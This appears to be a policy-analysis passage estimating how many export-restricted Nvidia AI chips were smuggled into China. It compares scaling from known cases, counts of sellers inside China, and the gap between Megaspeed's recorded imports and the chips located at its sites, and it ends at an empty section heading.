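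Tax evasion is a useful comparison because the US tax authority, the IRS, audits some people at random. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) studied these audits for 2006 to 2013 in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*. Auditors found that people had not reported 4% of their true income. The official estimate for the period, which adds a statistical allowance for what auditors miss, was 11%. The audits therefore found a little over a third of the estimated evasion, somewhat more than Epoch AI's 25%.

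But that is the share found among people the IRS had already decided to examine. Nobody fully audits a random sample of Nvidia's customers. A smuggler is caught only after attracting attention and then failing an inspection, so the overall detection rate could be well below a third even if chip inspectors were as good as tax auditors.

The averages also hide the kind of evasion that most resembles chip smuggling. Guyton and colleagues examined random audits of people like the taxpayers who disclosed hidden offshore assets under special enforcement programmes between 2009 and 2012. The audits had rarely detected the offshore evasion, even when it was going on at the time. Audits of individuals also missed unreported income from private businesses that are taxed through their owners. Separate audits of one common type of these businesses found about 20% of net business income unreported, five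 times what the audits of individuals had found.

Tax audits missed income partly because an auditor examining a business owner's personal return usually didn't examine the business too. Chip inspections can have the same weakness, as when Supermicro counted boxed servers at its customer's warehouses. If foreign intermediaries and shell companies hide chips as well as they hid income, a detection rate of 10% might be too high.

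The 33% for corporate fraud matches the result of a natural experiment. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for problems, as did investors and the press. Suppose that fraud had been equally common at these companies and at those with other auditors, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. Then the share of fraud normally detected is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients, which is about 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

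Applying those two ends to the discounted case list would give totals of about 630,000 and 340,000 H100e, but these aren't reliable bounds for chips. The 33% is an upper limit even for corporate fraud, because the new auditors probably missed some of it. The 33% is also a share of companies, whereas Epoch AI needs a share of chips, and catching half the smugglers wouldn't necessarily mean finding half the chips.

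More people also have a financial reason to expose corporate fraud than to expose chip smuggling. Shareholders lose money and sue, and short sellers can profit by finding a fraud first. In a smuggling case, the server maker and the brokers get paid and the Chinese buyer gets its servers, so no large group of people loses money when the smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppliers do have reasons to report suspicions, including the risk of prosecution, and a tip-off helped expose the Gatekeeper warehouse. On balance, I expect smuggling to be detected less often than fraud at large public companies. That makes Epoch AI's median of about 25% defensible, and its wide interval is easier still to defend.

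### Are the biggest schemes the easiest to catch?

Dividing every case by the same detection rate assumes that large and small smuggling schemes are equally likely to be caught. Large schemes may be easier to detect because they need more staff and warehouses, and their orders attract more checks. For example, the $120 million order that the broker "William" arranged was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. If investigators find most of the large schemes and few of the small ones, multiplying the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures by four will overestimate the total.

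Suppose investigators have exposed 80% of the chips in schemes of that size but only 10% of the rest. After all the discounts, the two big cases come to about 129,000 H100e, which scales up to 161,000. The smaller cases come to about 23,000, which scales up to nearly 230,000. The total is then about 390,000 H100e, most of it from small operators. Applying a single exposure rate of 24.5% to all the cases would give 620,000.

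Larger schemes could instead be harder to detect than smaller ones. Guyton and colleagues explain the poor detection of rich tax evaders with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to become harder to catch. Someone hiding $10 million has more reason to pay it than someone hiding $10,000. Similarly, a ring that moves a billion dollars of servers can afford replicas, leases and a plausible front company. If investigators had exposed 20% of the chips in the biggest schemes and 50% of the others, the total would be about 690,000 H100e.

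Evidence from corporate fraud is mixed on whether misconduct is more likely to be detected at larger companies. In the Andersen experiment, the detection rate for securities fraud was 47% at large companies and 29% at small ones, probably because lawyers prefer to sue companies with money. On two other measures of misconduct, the detection rate was somewhat higher at small companies.

Epoch AI's main argument for a fairly high detection rate is that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it. Customs officers have one chance to intercept a shipment, but an investigator who catches a repeat offender can use emails and bank records to find shipments from years earlier. For example, *The Decoder*'s "Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips" reports that US prosecutors charged two people behind ALX Solutions with illegal exports going back to October 2022, nearly three years before the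 alleged scheme ended. The case covers more than 20 shipments.

Smuggling rings that ship more often are more likely to be discovered. If each shipment has a 2% chance of exposing the whole scheme, the chance of discovery is 2% after one shipment, 33% after 20, and 87% after 100. Because busy rings move more chips, the average chip is much more likely to be discovered than the average ring. This supports Epoch AI's choice of a higher detection rate than a comparison with drug smuggling would suggest. But busy rings are also far more likely than occasional ones to be among the known cases, so a single detection rate can't be right for both.

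If the total is 620,000 H100e, nobody has exposed about 470,000 of them. That equals five or six more schemes the size of Supermicro's after discounts, or almost 200 deals the size of William's 2,400-chip order. Five more buyers as large as the front company in the Supermicro case could exist, spread across several server makers, but about 200 mid-sized deals seem more plausible.

The case list misses a smaller trade for which there is direct evidence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip H100 server in the Earthmade order. The Supermicro case was worth almost 190 times as much as all 50 shipments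 combined. Small shipments could be numerous and hard to detect and still add little to the total, unless there are tens of thousands of them.

### What has changed since April 2026

The case list goes out of date quickly because prosecutions take so long. *Tom's Hardware*'s "California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison" reports that the alleged Earthmade shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came only in October 2026, too late for Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI also notes the long gap between the hold on Supermicro's shipments to its suspicious customer and the indictment. By April 2026, chips smuggled in late 2025 had only had a few months to be discovered, so applying the same detection rate to both years probably undercounts 2025.

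Adding a new case to the list shouldn't automatically raise the estimated total. At the price in the 27-server order, Earthmade's $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. Adding them all and keeping the detection rate at 24.5% would raise the total by about 28,000 H100e. But the total already included an estimate of smuggling that nobody had found by April, and Earthmade may be part of it. In that case, the total stays at 620,000 and the detection rate rises to about 25.6%. The true adjustment to the case list is smaller either way, because some of the chips were A100s, worth less than a third of an H100e each, and some left in 2023.

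A new case should change the total only if it is surprising. Several more discoveries on the scale of Supermicro within a year would suggest that the detection rate assumed in April was too high. A long period with only small cases would suggest investigators had already found most of the big ones, or that the remaining big ones are better hidden.

For Megaspeed, the low end of the range now looks less likely. The US Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), and US authorities allege that it diverted advanced chips to China. Singapore is still investigating. The blacklisting is not a court finding, and the allegation doesn't show that all 50,000 chips went to China. Ruling out anything below 10,000 chips would raise the middle of the range from 25,000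 to 30,000 and the estimated total by about 36,000 H100e.

The two biggest cases might also overlap. Epoch AI treats them as separate because Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro indictment appear to be different firms, and Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia and from Aivres, a different server maker. *The Straits Times*' "What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?" says that US prosecutors are reportedly looking into whether entities linked to a former Megaspeed executive took part in attempts to smuggle Supermicro products. Supermicro denies that Megaspeed was ever a customer. Any chips counted in both cases would have to be subtracted once from the list, and after the multiplier is applied, the total would fall by more than three times that number.

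Sun's guilty plea strengthens the Supermicro allegations. The company's co-founder, who denies the charges, was due to go on trial on 2 November 2026, according to *Tom's Hardware*'s "Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China". Delivery records shown in court could greatly narrow Epoch AI's range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, though a conviction alone would do little to narrow it. The records might also show how many of the 80,000 chips were B200s.

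## Estimating the total from sellers inside China

Dealers who sell smuggled chips in cities such as Shenzhen have to be visible to customers, even though smugglers hide from customs officers and inspectors. Researchers can estimate the total by counting these sellers and multiplying by the average number of chips each one sells in a year. There was little of this market to count in 2023, so the earliest estimates started from the routes smugglers might use.

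### The 2023 forecasts

In October 2023 there was little public evidence of AI chip smuggling. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) cites reports from Shenzhen's electronics markets and a Chinese video of a person with four H100s. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in a few hundred chips that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. They also estimated how many chips could arrive in 2025 if people linked to China made a serious effort.

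Grunewald and Aird considered two smuggling routes. In one, many shell companies each buy a few chips from Nvidia's distributors. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 distributors in ten countries and assumed that 60% of them would be selling to shell companies at any given time. They also assumed that the number of distributors would grow by a factor of 1.7, that each would supply three shell companies, and that each shell company would buy 100 chips a year. After a 2% loss in transit, these figures give a total of about 6,300 chips a year.

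The published median for this route is 1,500, with a 95% interval of 10 to 190,000. The listed inputs give almost the same upper end, about 180,000, but a much higher lower end, about 220. At least one input in the simulation can presumably fall much closer to zero than the list suggests.

In the other route, a few real cloud companies buy servers in bulk and send a large part of them to China. The estimate for this route had a median of 14,000 chips and an interval of 900 to 210,000. Grunewald and Aird then weighed both results against their sense that smuggling is harder in practice than in theory. Their overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with an interval of 150 to 200,000 and a 20% chance of more than 25,000. The CNAS paper, which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist and published three weeks later, gave a looser estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

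Both forecasts now look much too low. Epoch AI converts the sales that the Financial Times uncovered in mid-2025 into about 24,000 chips over roughly three months, more than four times the central forecast of 5,500 for the whole year. Later central estimates for 2025 are 216,000 chips from ChinaTalk and 280,000 from Epoch AI, both above the top of the 2023 interval. These estimates come from models, so they can't prove that the forecasts were too low, but the reported sales are hard to reconcile with a total near 5,500.

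Grunewald and Aird partly anticipated how the trade would work. The customer in the Supermicro indictment, which allegedly bought servers in bulk and passed them on, resembles their cloud-company route, but on a far larger scale. They had expected large-scale smuggling to begin with Nvidia's next generation of chips. Just after they published their first forecast, however, the United States barred the A800 and H800, the close substitutes that China could still buy legally, which gave buyers a reason to start sooner.

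### What journalists found on sale in 2024

By the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Buyers usually got their chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000. Semafor describes the quantities as enough for a start-up or a small research institute, but not for a tech giant.

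The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips, and its reporters spoke to 11 of them. Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, describe one vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner showed the reporters photos and messages about a delivery of more than 2,000 chips for $103 million. Swanson and Fu still called the scale of the trade unclear.

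Adding the two counts together could count some sellers twice, because a shop with a stall in Shenzhen can also advertise online. The combined total ranges from about 100 sellers if the lists overlapped completely to about 170 if they didn't overlap at all. Neither newspaper counted sellers who don't advertise.

The reporting is much weaker on how many chips each seller moves. Many of the sellers in the Journal's reporting had only dozens of chips a month. At 50 a month, 75 sellers would move 45,000 chips a year. But one more seller moving 38,000 a year would nearly double that total, and the Financial Times later found that such a seller may well exist.

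### 132 listings

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, ran automated searches of the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, then checked each result by hand. They found 132 listings, 57 for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards.

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also stated how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

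**57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips**

The paper's implied stock of around 100,000 H100s comes from this data. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and use it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

That caution is justified. A stock of 1,200 chips is 150 servers, worth about $45 million at the price Semafor gives. It's hard to believe the average server listing had that much hardware behind it. More likely, many sellers were advertising what they thought a supplier could get them, and several may have had the same supplier in mind. The averages also come only from sellers who chose to state their stock and had an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

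The stock figure counts chips on offer in December 2024, while the paper's headline estimate of 140,000 counts chips smuggled in over the whole year, so the two are less consistent than they seem. If both were right, sellers would have been holding more than eight months' worth of imports in a market where buyers could get chips within weeks. The stock figure is also not an input to the 140,000 estimate.

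### Working the 2024 estimate by hand

Most of that calculation is a single multiplication:

**Smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller per year**

Grunewald and Fist start from the Journal's count of 70 sellers, which roughly matches what they found in their own search. Their 90% interval for the true number is 38 to 150, or about half to double that count.

They use a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for sales per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Their appendix doesn't specify what kind of interval this is, but Epoch AI, which reuses the numbers, treats it as a 95% interval. If both inputs are lognormal, the remaining calculation is simple enough for a pocket calculator.

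Each median is again the square root of the two ends multiplied together, and the product of the medians is the median of the total. Each input's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, divided by the width of the interval in standard deviations, which is 3.29 for a 90% interval and 3.92 for a 95% one. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so if the inputs are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the variance of the total on that scale.

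| | Interval | Median | Log standard deviation | Log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 38 to 150 (90%) | 75.5 | 0.417 | 0.174 |
| Chips per seller per year | 204 to 12,000 (95%) | 1,565 | 1.039 | 1.080 |
| **Total chips** | **19,000 to 750,000 (90%)** | **118,000** | **1.120** | **1.255** |

Epoch AI reports the published 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000 chips, which is close to the result of the hand calculation. Treating the sales range as a 90% interval instead would widen the result to between 14,000 and a million chips, which is further from the published interval.

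The remaining gap in the median comes mostly from the cloud-company route, which Grunewald and Fist kept from the 2023 work. They assume between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. This route alone gives a median of roughly 65,000 chips. They assign a 75% chance that only the small sellers matter, a 20% chance that both routes do, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. Combining the first two cases in those proportions and ignoring the third raises the median from 118,000 to about 135,000.

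### Sales per seller matter most

Uncertainty about sales per seller accounts for 86% of the total log variance (1.080 of 1.255). If researchers learned that there were exactly 75 sellers, the 90% interval would shrink only to between 21,000 and 650,000 chips. If they learned instead that the average seller moved exactly 1,565 chips a year, it would shrink to between 59,000 and 235,000. An accurate sales ledger from one seller would therefore narrow the estimate more than a long list of new shops would, but only if that seller was typical.

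Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. Their model uses that average as the bottom of its range for sales per seller, and the range's median is almost eight times higher. Using the tally's average instead would give a total of only about 15,000 chips for 2024.

Grunewald and Fist chose the higher range because some reports describe regular orders of hundreds of chips per month, and because three deals were for about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those deals alone total about 9,200 chips, so an average of 200 per seller does look too low. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about and cover big deals. A median of 1,565 chips means the average seller moves about 16 servers a month, which seems high for shops that mostly told the Journal they had dozens of chips. The estimate can be right only if there were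 some very large sellers whom nobody had properly documented in 2024.

### The Financial Times' billion dollars

Evidence of at least one such seller came in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025). Reuters could not verify the finding. Nvidia didn't directly dispute the amount in its reply to Reuters, but said that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient because Nvidia supports only authorised products.

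Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that the newspaper estimated the $1 billion value of the shipments from contracts it had reviewed. Several distributors started selling B200s in May, so much of the trade may have taken place in less than three months.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips (44,000 H100e), 55% of them B200s. That implies a price of almost $42,000 per chip. The broker "William" handled an order at $50,000 per chip, and at that price $1 billion would buy only 20,000 chips. The number of chips could also be higher, since the newspaper gave $1 billion as a minimum.

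One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the total. At Epoch AI's implied price, that is about 9,600 chips in a quarter, a rate of about 38,000 a year. That rate is more than three times the top of the range Grunewald and Fist used for an average seller.

At an annual rate, all the sales in the report come to about 96,000 chips. This misses some sales, because the reporters can't have seen every contract. But the rate may also be unusually high, because the H20 ban had just cut off the main legal supply and buyers were in a hurry. The figure is roughly similar to the hand calculation for 2024, which gives some support to the model's order of magnitude.

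### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI's resale model builds on Grunewald and Fist's and extends it through 2025. One change is in how the model handles differences between sellers. Grunewald and Fist draw a single average sales figure and apply it to every seller, so all 75 sellers are tiny in some simulation runs and enormous in others. Epoch AI considers the resulting interval unrealistically wide.

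The opposite approach is to draw each seller's sales separately. Big and small sellers would then mostly cancel out, and the same inputs would give a median of about 200,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 95,000 to 420,000. Epoch AI considers that interval too narrow because sellers share the same suppliers, customers and export rules. It uses an intermediate approach, in which each seller's sales vary separately but a shared shock also moves the whole market up or down.

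Both extremes have a mean of about 220,000 chips. The median is much lower under Grunewald and Fist's approach because a few runs in which all 75 sellers are enormous raise the mean without changing the median. Two researchers could therefore agree on every input and still publish central estimates of 118,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI's median should fall between these before its other adjustments, though Epoch AI doesn't publish how strong the 2024 shock is.

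For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because journalists published fewer counts that year and the market could have grown or shrunk. The median falls from 75 to 63 sellers, so any growth in the 2025 estimate has to come from other inputs.

To account for the H20 ban, Epoch AI splits the year into the months before, during and after it, and assumes sellers could be larger from April to July. To allow for Gate of the Era, it sets the 99th percentile of sales at 40,000 chips a year, compared with about 17,600 under the usual range.

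If the three periods of 2025 varied independently, high and low draws would partly cancel, and the estimate for 2025 would look more certain than the one for 2024, even though the evidence for it is thinner. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying all three periods by the same random factor, which lies between 0.6 and 1.65 about two thirds of the time.

Epoch AI then allows for chips that never pass through the dealers. It assumes that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, and divides the dealers' total by that share. This raises the total by 22% if the share is 82%, and by 75% if it is 57%.

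The estimate from sellers for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million, which is higher than the 530,000 from known diversion cases. Newer chips add a lot to the total. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, so an average chip smuggled that year counts as about 1.7 H100e.

The 2024 total also depends on how chips are converted to H100e. ChinaTalk reuses Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips for that year and counts them as 140,000 H100e, arguing that smugglers had little reason to bring in older models. Epoch AI reads the same estimate as including about a third A100s, which reduces the total to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's 2025 simulation is also sensitive to its assumptions. When ChinaTalk raised the lower bound on smuggling after the Supermicro indictment, the median rose from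 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Fake and repeated listings

Some of the sellers are surely not real. The Journal had direct contact with 25 of its 70 distributors, and Grunewald and Fist describe those 25 as the ones it could verify. Counting only those 25 would reduce the hand calculation from 118,000 chips to 39,000, but that would be too strict, because failing to reach a seller doesn't show that the seller is fake. The lower end of Grunewald and Fist's range, 38 sellers, already allows for nearly half of the 70 being fake or duplicate storefronts.

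Outright counterfeits are probably a small part of the problem. In Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024), New York Times reporter Ana Swanson said experts had told her that faking such advanced products on this scale would be very difficult, but that some of the chips might be refurbished older Nvidia models.

Refurbished chips are a bigger problem for a count of smuggling. China legally imported about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, and their owners can sell them. An A100 on Taobao today is a restricted chip, but it may never have been smuggled. Grunewald and Fist make a similar point about the small cases from 2023, which mostly involved A100s. They don't explain how they separated old legal stock from smuggled stock in their 132 listings, and it may be impossible to do so from a photograph. This problem doesn't affect H100s in the 2024 count, because China had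 no legal supply of them. If a third of the restricted chips on sale in 2024 had been legal imports, the hand calculation would fall to 79,000.

### Chips that dealers sell twice

A chip can pass through several dealers before anyone uses it. If an importer sells 100 chips to a distributor, the distributor sells them to a shop, and the shop sells them to a start-up, the three sellers together report 300 sales, even though only 100 chips entered China.

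Neither Grunewald and Fist nor Epoch AI describes a correction for counting the same chips more than once, but the evidence suggests they need one. Most of the sellers whom journalists interviewed said they worked with multiple distributors, and some of those distributors may be in the same count. According to Export Compliance Daily, the distributors in the Financial Times report sold to suppliers of data centres, who then served AI companies, so those chips changed hands at least twice within China.

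The size of the error depends on how many sellers in each chain researchers have counted. If the average chip appears in the sales of 1.5 counted sellers, the total is 50% too high, and correcting it reduces 118,000 chips to 79,000. If the average chip appears in the sales of two, the corrected total is half the original. Second-hand sales add to the error, since a chip smuggled in 2024 and resold in 2025 can count as a new arrival in both years.

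Researchers could check for double counting by asking sellers where they got their stock and whom they sold it to, though sellers have little reason to answer. Serial numbers in photographs would help more, because the same number in two listings would reveal a duplicate.

### Buyers who import directly

Direct imports, by contrast, make the estimate too low. A large company that sets up its own foreign buyer does not need to advertise or visit a shop. Grunewald and Fist also expect big buyers to negotiate with suppliers further up the chain, where prices are lower and deliveries more reliable. Any search of Taobao would miss those sales.

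Epoch AI bases its 82% partly on the known diversion cases, all of which went through middlemen. But middlemen are easier to find, because they deal with many customers and sometimes talk to reporters, while a company that imports only for itself can keep the arrangement among a few employees. The known cases would probably look much the same if direct importers brought in half of the chips.

It's also unclear what the 82% measures. Epoch AI introduces it as the share of smuggled chips that pass through resellers whom investigative reporters could detect, but justifies it by citing the use of middlemen in general. The two shares can be very different. In William's deal, a company in eastern China ordered 2,400 chips through a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a shell company there. A count of shops in Shenzhen would not have included this broker, although he was a middleman.

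Suppose that 82% of chips do go through middlemen, but that the counts cover the sellers of only half of those chips. The counts would then capture 41% of the trade, and Epoch AI's estimate of 700,000 H100e would become 1.4 million. This probably overstates the undercount, because the upper end of 150 sellers already allows for dealers who don't advertise. If the counts also include each chip twice on average, the two errors cancel and the total returns to 700,000.

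## Comparing recorded shipments with what is found at the other end

Scaling up from known cases and counting sellers both require guesses about smuggling that nobody has seen. The residual method starts from shipments that somebody did record, and checks how many of the chips are still where they should be:

**Unexplained chips = chips shipped to a buyer or country − chips located there**

Some of the unexplained chips may be in China. Others may be in a warehouse, on a ship or with another customer, and some may not exist because one of the two records is wrong. An analyst has to check these other explanations before calling any of the unexplained chips smuggled.

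Small errors in the two records can produce a large error in the difference between them. If a company imported 136,000 chips and inspectors located 86,000, the gap is 50,000. Lowering the first figure by 10% and raising the second by 10% shrinks the gap to about 28,000. Doing the reverse widens it to about 72,000.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

The second-largest entry on Epoch AI's case list is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and counts the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a major customer. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data put this at about 136,000 chips. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to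 some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than in the customs data.

Epoch AI values the 50,000 missing chips at $1.7 billion, which matches the imports' average price of about $34,000 per chip, but the missing chips may not be a representative mix of the imports. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, so the records list over 68,000 Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older chips. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres.

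These numbers are hard to reconcile. If "a few thousand" means 5,000 and the 86,000 comes from the same visits, the other 81,000 chips must be older models, at least 13,000 more than the customs records contain. At least 63,000 Blackwells would then be missing, but the surplus of older chips would make the total shortfall look smaller. That many B200s would equal about 160,000 H100e, compared with 111,000 for Megaspeed on Epoch AI's list.

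The count of 86,000 may include Blackwells that Nvidia found outside the data centres. The customs figure is a minimum and may be too low, because chips bought from a supplier already in Malaysia would not cross a border. Epoch AI's model uses 50,000 as the upper limit for the number of missing chips, but either possibility makes that limit unreliable.

### Servers in storage

Much of the gap could be unopened stock. According to Cryptopolitan, Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before mid-May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The Trump administration later scrapped that system. A company rushing to beat a deadline may well buy more servers than it can plug in. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that US workers found Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia.

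Megaspeed's electricity supply also suggests that a lot of its hardware would probably have been idle in late 2025 even if it never sent a chip to China. Its largest site by far had 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That is enough for about 33,000 B200s at Epoch AI's figure of 2,080 watts each, or about 46,000 H100s at roughly 1,500 watts each. Running all 136,000 chips would take around 240 megawatts if half were Blackwells.

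Nvidia says it checked the warehouses too. One of its officials told Bloomberg the inspections had confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. Nvidia's public statements also became more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips shipped to Megaspeed were where they were supposed to be, and a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If even 5% of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, that would be 6,800 chips.

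Timing may explain some of the gap. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which summarises a New York Times report. If half of it arrived by the end of November and each chip cost $40,000, the import total includes about 10,000 chips that may have arrived after Nvidia's visit.

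Repeating the count has become harder. By February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, which owns Megaspeed's largest site, had given all 68.4 megawatts of the site's capacity to another cloud company. Free Malaysia Today reports that it is unclear what happened to the servers. They may have moved to another site or changed owners, so their absence from the old building would be weak evidence of smuggling.

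*Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed said in November 2026 it had hired a US law firm to count its chips. A list of serial numbers and locations from that count would be much more useful than a statement that everything is in order. Nvidia now plans to require buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where their servers are. The software could replace some future inspections, but it will not find servers on which it was never installed.

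### The other Megaspeed totals

Reporting on Megaspeed includes several larger sums, and adding them together would count some hardware more than once. For example, the $800 million of shipments overlaps with the $4.6 billion of imports in October and November 2025.

The largest figure is $13.3 billion. It covers 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek report based on a Reuters investigation. Business Today reports that the records include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. The same machines could be counted in a customer's deposit, the order it pays for and a loan to finance them, so the total can be much larger than the value of the hardware.

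Two of the entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both entries amend an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad, and the documents don't show that any hardware went to China. Each works out to about $3.45 million per system, which would be a believable price for a rack of 72 Blackwells, at $48,000 per chip. If all 1,055 systems were such racks, they would hold about 76,000 chips.

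The $7.5 billion figure is explicitly about smuggling, but it has the least support. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* attributes it to an unnamed report, which claims that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped smuggle about 240,000 chips into China. That is 76% more chips than Megaspeed is known to have imported. The allegedly smuggled chips were also mostly H100s and H200s, while most of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells. If the claim is true, many of the chips must have come from outside Megaspeed's recorded imports.

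| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion, 136,000 chips | Recorded imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | How many chips left again |
| Over $800 million | Shipments to the Malaysian subsidiary, October 2025 to February 2026 | How much the import total already includes |
| $13.3 billion | Internal contract approvals, 2024 and 2025 | How much hardware the contracts led to |
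| $7.5 billion, 240,000 chips | Alleged smuggling linked to the founder | Where the chips came from, and the evidence for the number |

### The servers in Shanghai

Some restricted chips have turned up at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. Bloomberg obtained filings showing that Chinese companies pledged servers there as collateral for loans. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* lists 193 pledged servers, of which Gigabyte made 119, Supermicro 52 and Dell 22. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* adds 32 servers with H200s, a server with Nvidia's GB200, and a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips.

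If the ordinary servers held eight chips each and no server appears twice, the filings cover roughly 1,900 chips, less than 4% of Megaspeed's 50,000-chip gap. The filings list only hardware that companies borrowed against, so the site may contain many more chips. Local media say the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, but that plan doesn't show that the servers arrived.

Megaspeed is indirectly connected to the site. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed showed a rendering of the project and described it as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the GB300 rack, says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of "ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there.

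At least some of the servers reached Shanghai by another route. Dell sold the 22 servers, which contained 176 H800 chips, to Aperia, a different Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI lists Aperia separately, so assigning those chips to Megaspeed as well would count them twice.

Gigabyte has traced the GB300 rack to an unnamed Malaysian customer, which received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says the customer signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The day Gigabyte announced this, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Officials could then compare each large Malaysian buyer's purchases with its installed servers.

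### The blacklisting and the denials

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its trade blacklist. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the filing's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Because this wording covers what a company might do later as well as what it has done, it is of little use for working out how many chips are missing or where they went.

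Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The US Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed when the blacklisting took effect.

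Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". But Nvidia has limited knowledge of where its hardware goes. It put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, and the $800 million of shipments to the Malaysian subsidiary came after that. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued.

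### Two customs records of the same trade

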